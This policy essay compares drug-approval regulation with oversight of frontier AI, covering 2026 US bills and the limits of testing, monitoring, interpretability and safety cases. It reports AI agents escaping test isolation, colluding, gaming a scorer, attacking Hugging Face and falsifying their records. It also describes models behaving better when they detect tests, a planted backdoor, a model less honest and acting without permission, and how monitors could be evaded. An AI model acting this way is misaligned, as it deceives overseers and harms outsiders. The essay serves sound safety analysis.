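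### Washington in 2026

In early May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared a planned system for reviewing AI models to the FDA. Trump was due to sign the order for this system on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

The leaked draft was much weaker than drug regulation. Companies could have chosen whether to let the government examine their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and one clause specified that the order did not authorize mandatory licensing. Görgen also objects to the choice of the National Security Agency as examiner, because it would have tested the models in secret, whereas the FDA publishes its evaluations and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

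Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the order asks developers to submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Agencies were to develop classified tests to decide which models the order covers.

Ten days later the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Members of both parties asked what legal basis the controls had. The US now had voluntary tests that companies didn't need to pass, and the government could halt a model regardless of the results. Under approval regulation, the government would have used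 test results to decide whether to allow a model.

Krishnan rejected that idea on 3 July. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the *Financial Times*, adding that it would never happen under Trump.

Congress was considering other approaches. On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill would impose greater duties on larger developers. The largest would have to hire licensed experts to judge whether their safety plans were adequate, including for models they used only internally. On the same day Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down.

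Politico revealed on 16 October that Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. The table compares it with the other two, using CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and the reports already mentioned.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
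|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model; the strictest duties apply above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers of the most powerful models | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before |
| Who checks | Experts licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developer may pay | Companies report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days |
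| When the government can stop a model | Catastrophic risk is imminent | There is a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | After a reportable incident |
| Who decides | The government, with limited review by the courts | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting other agencies |

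Anthropic's draft also covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Under all three bills, a company could release a model without first getting the government's permission. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it apparently would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat in the House, wants to make government review of the most advanced models compulsory, which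 is closer to drug approval.

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. In September Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would leave in force stricter state laws, some of which the original would have overridden. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

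Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new House meets on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Lieu also wanted the AI Kill Switch Act passed before January, but it was still in committee in late November. The new majorities may prefer stronger rules, but Trump can veto them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

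### The burden of proof and the missing test

People who argue about an FDA for AI often confuse the question of who should bear the burden of proof with the question of whether any available test could meet it.

Thalidomide is a strong argument for making the company prove that its product is safe. Frances Kelsey could hold the drug back simply because Merrell had not shown that it was safe. Under a rule like the one in Anthropic's draft, she would have had to show a foreseeable and imminent risk to block it, and Merrell could have started selling thalidomide in the US.

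But Merrell could have attempted what Kelsey was asking for, since tests on pregnant animals were already possible. For some dangers from AI, nobody yet knows what experiment to ask for, and making the company responsible for the proof doesn't change that. A strict regulator would then have to refuse every model, and one under pressure to approve models might accept tests that prove little.

A weak test can still be worth requiring, but businesses might trust its results too much. Suppose five in 100 new models are dangerous and the test catches two of them. The regulator approves the other 98, of which three, or about 3%, are dangerous. That is better than 5%, but businesses might take approval as proof of safety and give approved models more access to their systems than they would give untested ones, which could easily cancel the benefit.

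Developers can already test some narrower claims. A company could show how often its model refuses a defined set of dangerous requests, or pay skilled attackers to try to steal the parameters. A regulator could reasonably withhold approval until it had those results. It would still have to decide whether to approve a model that passed every available test but might have dangers the tests can't detect. The company could release that model under Anthropic's draft, but not under Hinton's standard.

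## Which conditions fail for catastrophic AI risk

A drug that has passed every trial can still have dangers nobody has found, and so can an AI model that has passed every test. Regulators approve the drug anyway because the harm is normally bounded, independent between patients and detectable in time. All three conditions are in doubt for an AI model that might be able to cause a catastrophe.

### When copies fail together

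Two patients on the same drug have different livers, genes and habits, so doctors learn something new from each. When a company offers a chatbot to a million people, every copy runs on the same parameters. The copies' answers vary because requests differ and word choice is partly random, but a request that gets a harmful answer from one copy will probably get one from the others too. If the flaw is in the parameters, every copy shares it, so testing more copies adds little new evidence.

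In July 2026, copies also worked together. OpenAI was using tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools, in a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

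Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but assumed the program would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never added such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around one, and their efforts led to the attack.

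The agents also divided up the work. While one agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, because the results would help the others.

Testing agents one at a time could easily miss the risk that many of them attack together. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack on its own, but six in ten would join an attack already under way. Among 1,200 such agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one starts an attack, and about 700 would then take part. Someone who had tested the agents only one at a time would expect one or two attackers.

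METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was left out except what the report points out. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to these terms and wanted the law to force companies to admit investigators after serious incidents. The same page quotes an agent that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, so agents in the same situation didn't all act the same way.

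Identical copies make testing easier because a developer can run a model a thousand times from the same starting point, changing one detail each time to see what triggers a failure. A doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time, so medicine needs large randomised groups.

A developer can also correct every copy of a model at once, whereas a drug company cannot quickly remove a drug from the blood of patients who have taken it. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that halts its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order.

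This is a good reply when the developer has noticed the fault and runs the model on its own computers. It doesn't help if someone has stolen the parameters or the developer has published them. The correction may also miss the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether copies colluded, whether particular training produced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address it. A full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's test used several different models, so the cause may be something their training had in common, and replacing one model might not remove it.

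Regulators already handle some medical products whose harm can spread. Carpenter and Ezell point out that infectious disease specialists often know at least some of the warning signs. Nobody has a comparable list for groups of AI agents, though METR's report is a start.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Patients in a trial usually know they are in one. This may change their behavior, for example by making them take their tablets more regularly, but it can't change which proteins modafinil binds to. The patients on placebo also know about the trial, so the comparison remains fair. When a company tests an AI model, the model itself may notice the test and behave differently because of it.

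In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut the rate of such behaviour from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and in an experimental training run the share of test responses containing such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers showed that this reasoning made the models behave better, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

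Those figures count only the times a model mentioned the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can recognise tests when asked directly. They collected 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally.

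Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

All the models also tended to rate records written by Anthropic's models as closer to real use, regardless of who had been using those models, and Li and colleagues could only partly correct for this. The study measures how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. It doesn't show how often they think about being tested when nobody asks, or whether they act on it.

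If models behave differently when they recognise a test, a bigger test doesn't help. For example, if a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tasks it recognises as tests, adding more tests that it recognises only makes the estimate of the 0.1% rate more precise.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate of misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 1.05% |
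| 90% | 0.29% |
| 99% | 0.12% |

More tests would give the company a more precise estimate of the figure in the right-hand column, but would not bring that estimate any closer to 2%. The error can also go the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation than in real use because it has worked out that nobody will be hurt.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real use. For example, they can take a real conversation, delete the last answer and have the new model write another. Li and colleagues tried this while studying how the author of a record affects its rating. Even after a model had rewritten as many as nine messages, the ratings depended on which model had written the original. A new model might therefore learn to notice that it is continuing another model's conversation.

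Companies can also turn failures in real use into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew it, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited access. Doctors do something similar when reports of harm lead to a new study, but someone has to notice the failure first.

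OpenAI now relies heavily on monitoring to notice such failures. Its system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes anything suspicious to other AI models to investigate, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

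OpenAI replayed the July attack to see whether the new system would have caught it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weak evidence because the designers already knew about the attack. A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a fault in the network's settings. The system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and someone began to investigate three minutes later.

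A monitor has to be very accurate when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose models take ten million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a monitor catches all ten but also flags one harmless action in 10,000. It will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, and only about one in 100 will be real. Checking each one for half an hour would take about 63 people working eight-hour days. AI investigators could sort the alarms instead, but they may miss the same things as the model they are checking.

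Monitoring may also get harder as it becomes more important. OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can't learn to control a very powerful AI system by trial and error. Their argument has four steps:

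1. Developers train a model without directly choosing its goals, so a very capable one will probably pursue something nobody intended.
2. People might interfere with those goals, so the system has a reason to behave well until it can stop them.
3. Any failure before that point comes from a system too weak to win, so people can correct it.
4. The first failure after that point is one they can't correct, because the system is able to prevent them.

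A method that controlled the weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time on a much stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but they can't bring the probe back if something breaks, and many probes have failed.

Someone can doubt the first step and still accept the problem with testing. A test in which a model can't take control doesn't show what it would do if it could. A trial in which it could take control would put everyone at risk, so the ruin argument rules it out.

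In 2022, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, replied to an earlier version of the argument. He agreed that people must get the critical case right the first time, but disagreed that they can learn little beforehand. He expected weaker systems to fail in smaller ways first, and thought researchers could study those failures and try out solutions. He was less confident that governments and companies would respond sensibly to the warnings.

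The break-in at Hugging Face fits his expectation of smaller failures. It was serious, but people could stop the agents, study what they had done and change the safeguards. The agents had exchanged messages for days in July, but in September the alarm came within minutes. OpenAI had learned something about catching such behaviour, though it had not stopped a model from trying again.

One of METR's investigators drew a gloomier lesson in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". METR's findings give some reason for this worry. The agents looked for ways to change the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Agents better at this might leave investigators much less to learn from, and Christiano's reply depends on failures staying visible as well as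 small.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject more of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system's power depends on what people allow it to control as well as on its intelligence. They expect businesses to adopt AI slowly in risky areas, which leaves time to correct mistakes. They recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering from them, whatever the cause. For example, a bank that requires two employees to approve every large transfer limits its losses whether the order came from a thief, a software fault or an AI agent.

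Resilience limits harm through defenses outside the model, so it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do. These defenses also protect against human attackers, so they are worth building even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong. Slow adoption is less reassuring since July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. That attack didn't depend on how quickly other businesses were adopting AI.

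Yudkowsky and Soares would also object that a system much more capable than people could get past the bank's second employee, perhaps by deceiving both employees. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any system will get so far ahead of the people defending against it, who will have AI too. Small failures can show whether defences are keeping up with today's models, but not whether they will keep up with future ones, which is the main disagreement between the two sides.

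### A new product at every dose

In a first human trial, researchers raise the dose of one drug. A more capable AI model is like a different drug at a higher dose, so the earlier model's results are only a rough guide to the new one, even if the company trained both with similar methods.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a newer model can behave worse than its predecessor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, which is how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. The tests caught the problem, but good results for GPT-6 Astra would have given false reassurance about its successor.

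OpenAI has tried something like a lower first dose. In August 2026, it said it was delaying its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards success, while it did smaller runs and checked how the models behaved. This is sensible, but the large run will produce a different model, and a danger that appears only in more capable models could be absent from the smaller runs.

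Developers also lack a good unit of dose. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed capability limits that a company could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. InfoCom reports that they would base the limits on several tests, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the figures come from its internal code.

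Anaesthetists can use MAC without a theory of anaesthesia because it measures an effect on patients. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but nobody knows how low it must fall before the model could escape its developer's control. Altman and Brockman accept that even a well-behaved system may need limits. They argue that people could lose control of a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded their understanding.

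### Tests that harm outsiders

Doctors must normally get consent from the people in a drug trial, and the drug can harm few others. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three other companies during tests (linked from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). OpenAI and Anthropic had both been trying to find out what their models could do before anyone came to harm.

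Testers can protect outsiders by running the whole test in a simulation, where a model can attack only imitation targets. But the model may behave differently in the real world.

Cutting a model off from the internet has a similar drawback. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company decided after the July attack to train its frontier models without live internet access. It uses several layers of isolation and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This protects outsiders, but users will give the finished model internet access, and a model may more easily recognise a test if nothing outside responds. Drug developers also have to choose between cells in a dish, which can't suffer, and volunteers, who can show what the drug does to a whole body. They normally resolve this by giving a few volunteers a very low dose. To do the equivalent, AI developers would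 need a model weak enough to be harmless but similar enough to the strong one to be informative.

### Looking inside the model

When a trial is impossible, the FDA may give more weight to evidence about how a treatment works, as it proposes to do in the plausible mechanism pathway. Interpretability could provide similar evidence for AI. If researchers could read a model's goals from its internal computations, they could learn what those goals are before the model acts on them.

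Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and wrote that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He described an exercise in which one Anthropic team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

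Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Today's tools give only an approximate, incomplete account of a model's computations, so failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none. Nanda thinks behavioural tests can't provide high confidence either. He recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch things the others miss.

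At the end of 2026, the evidence supports Nanda's more modest claim. Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed the field in November (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026) and found that whether understanding a model makes it safer remains largely untested. They also criticise researchers for often accepting plausible explanations without testing them rigorously. Cardiologists did much the same when they assumed that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives.

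Barez and colleagues give a good reason to look inside a model. Two models can produce identical answers by different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails in new situations. Testing their answers can't distinguish them until such a situation arises.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden weaknesses when they gave 2024. Testing the model only with instructions that gave 2023 would not have revealed the problem. Standard safety training failed to remove the unsafe behaviour. Training the model on examples designed to provoke that behaviour often taught it to hide the behaviour better.

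Other researchers then built a probe, a simple statistical tool that detects a pattern in a model's internal activity. It predicted whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear, with a score above 0.99 on the scale Li and colleagues use. But detecting the behaviour was easier than removing it. The researchers also knew the flaw was there because they had planted it themselves, an advantage that a developer looking for an unknown flaw would not have.

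Probes therefore resemble the hERG test, which detects one known danger in a new drug but gives little information about others. They are already useful in this role, and OpenAI uses them as the first layer of its monitoring. Researchers can now show that a model contains a particular pattern, and sometimes that changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour, but they can't yet show that a frontier model has no dangerous goals.

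### Safety cases before training

Engineers often can't test a whole nuclear power station to destruction, so they write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. It can combine tests, theory and descriptions of safeguards, and it should show how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion.

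A developer might argue that an AI model can't do something dangerous, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it gets weaker as models improve. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules, so it could no longer rely on Astra being incapable of them. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, weakens the argument that it wouldn't try, because good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it. As these two arguments weaken, developers have to depend more on their safeguards.

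On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply much earlier than a check before release, and might have caught the weaknesses that let agents escape during a test. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

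Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a rate at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run, and that training should pause automatically if nobody answers an urgent alarm in time. The guidelines don't cover how a finished model is used, inside or outside the company.

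By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review at each stage, from training to public release. It said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring during training. If one safeguard fails, another should stop the harm or at least raise an alarm.

How much protection several safeguards give depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past three safeguards, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. But a single cause, such as a model that can both break out and mislead its monitors, might disable all three one time in 1,000. A safety case that assumed independence would then understate the risk by a factor of 1,000, even if its failure rate for each safeguard was nearly right. OpenAI uses AI models to review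 the behaviour of other AI models, so it would need evidence that the reviewing models don't share the weaknesses of the models they review.

The people who write the safety case may also be too optimistic. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the managers with a veto all work for the company that wants to finish the training. The guidelines also suggest tying a manager's performance review to safety, which would give the manager some reason to be strict, but an outside regulator would have less to lose by saying no.

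Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, though a mathematical guarantee was probably impossible. Nobody has yet produced a convincing limit for a frontier model. A safety case can currently support a narrower claim, such as that a particular training run can continue in a closed environment because the developer has tested the barriers and can stop the run within seconds. A reviewer can ask what would happen if the barriers and the monitors failed together, and refuse permission if the developer has no good answer.
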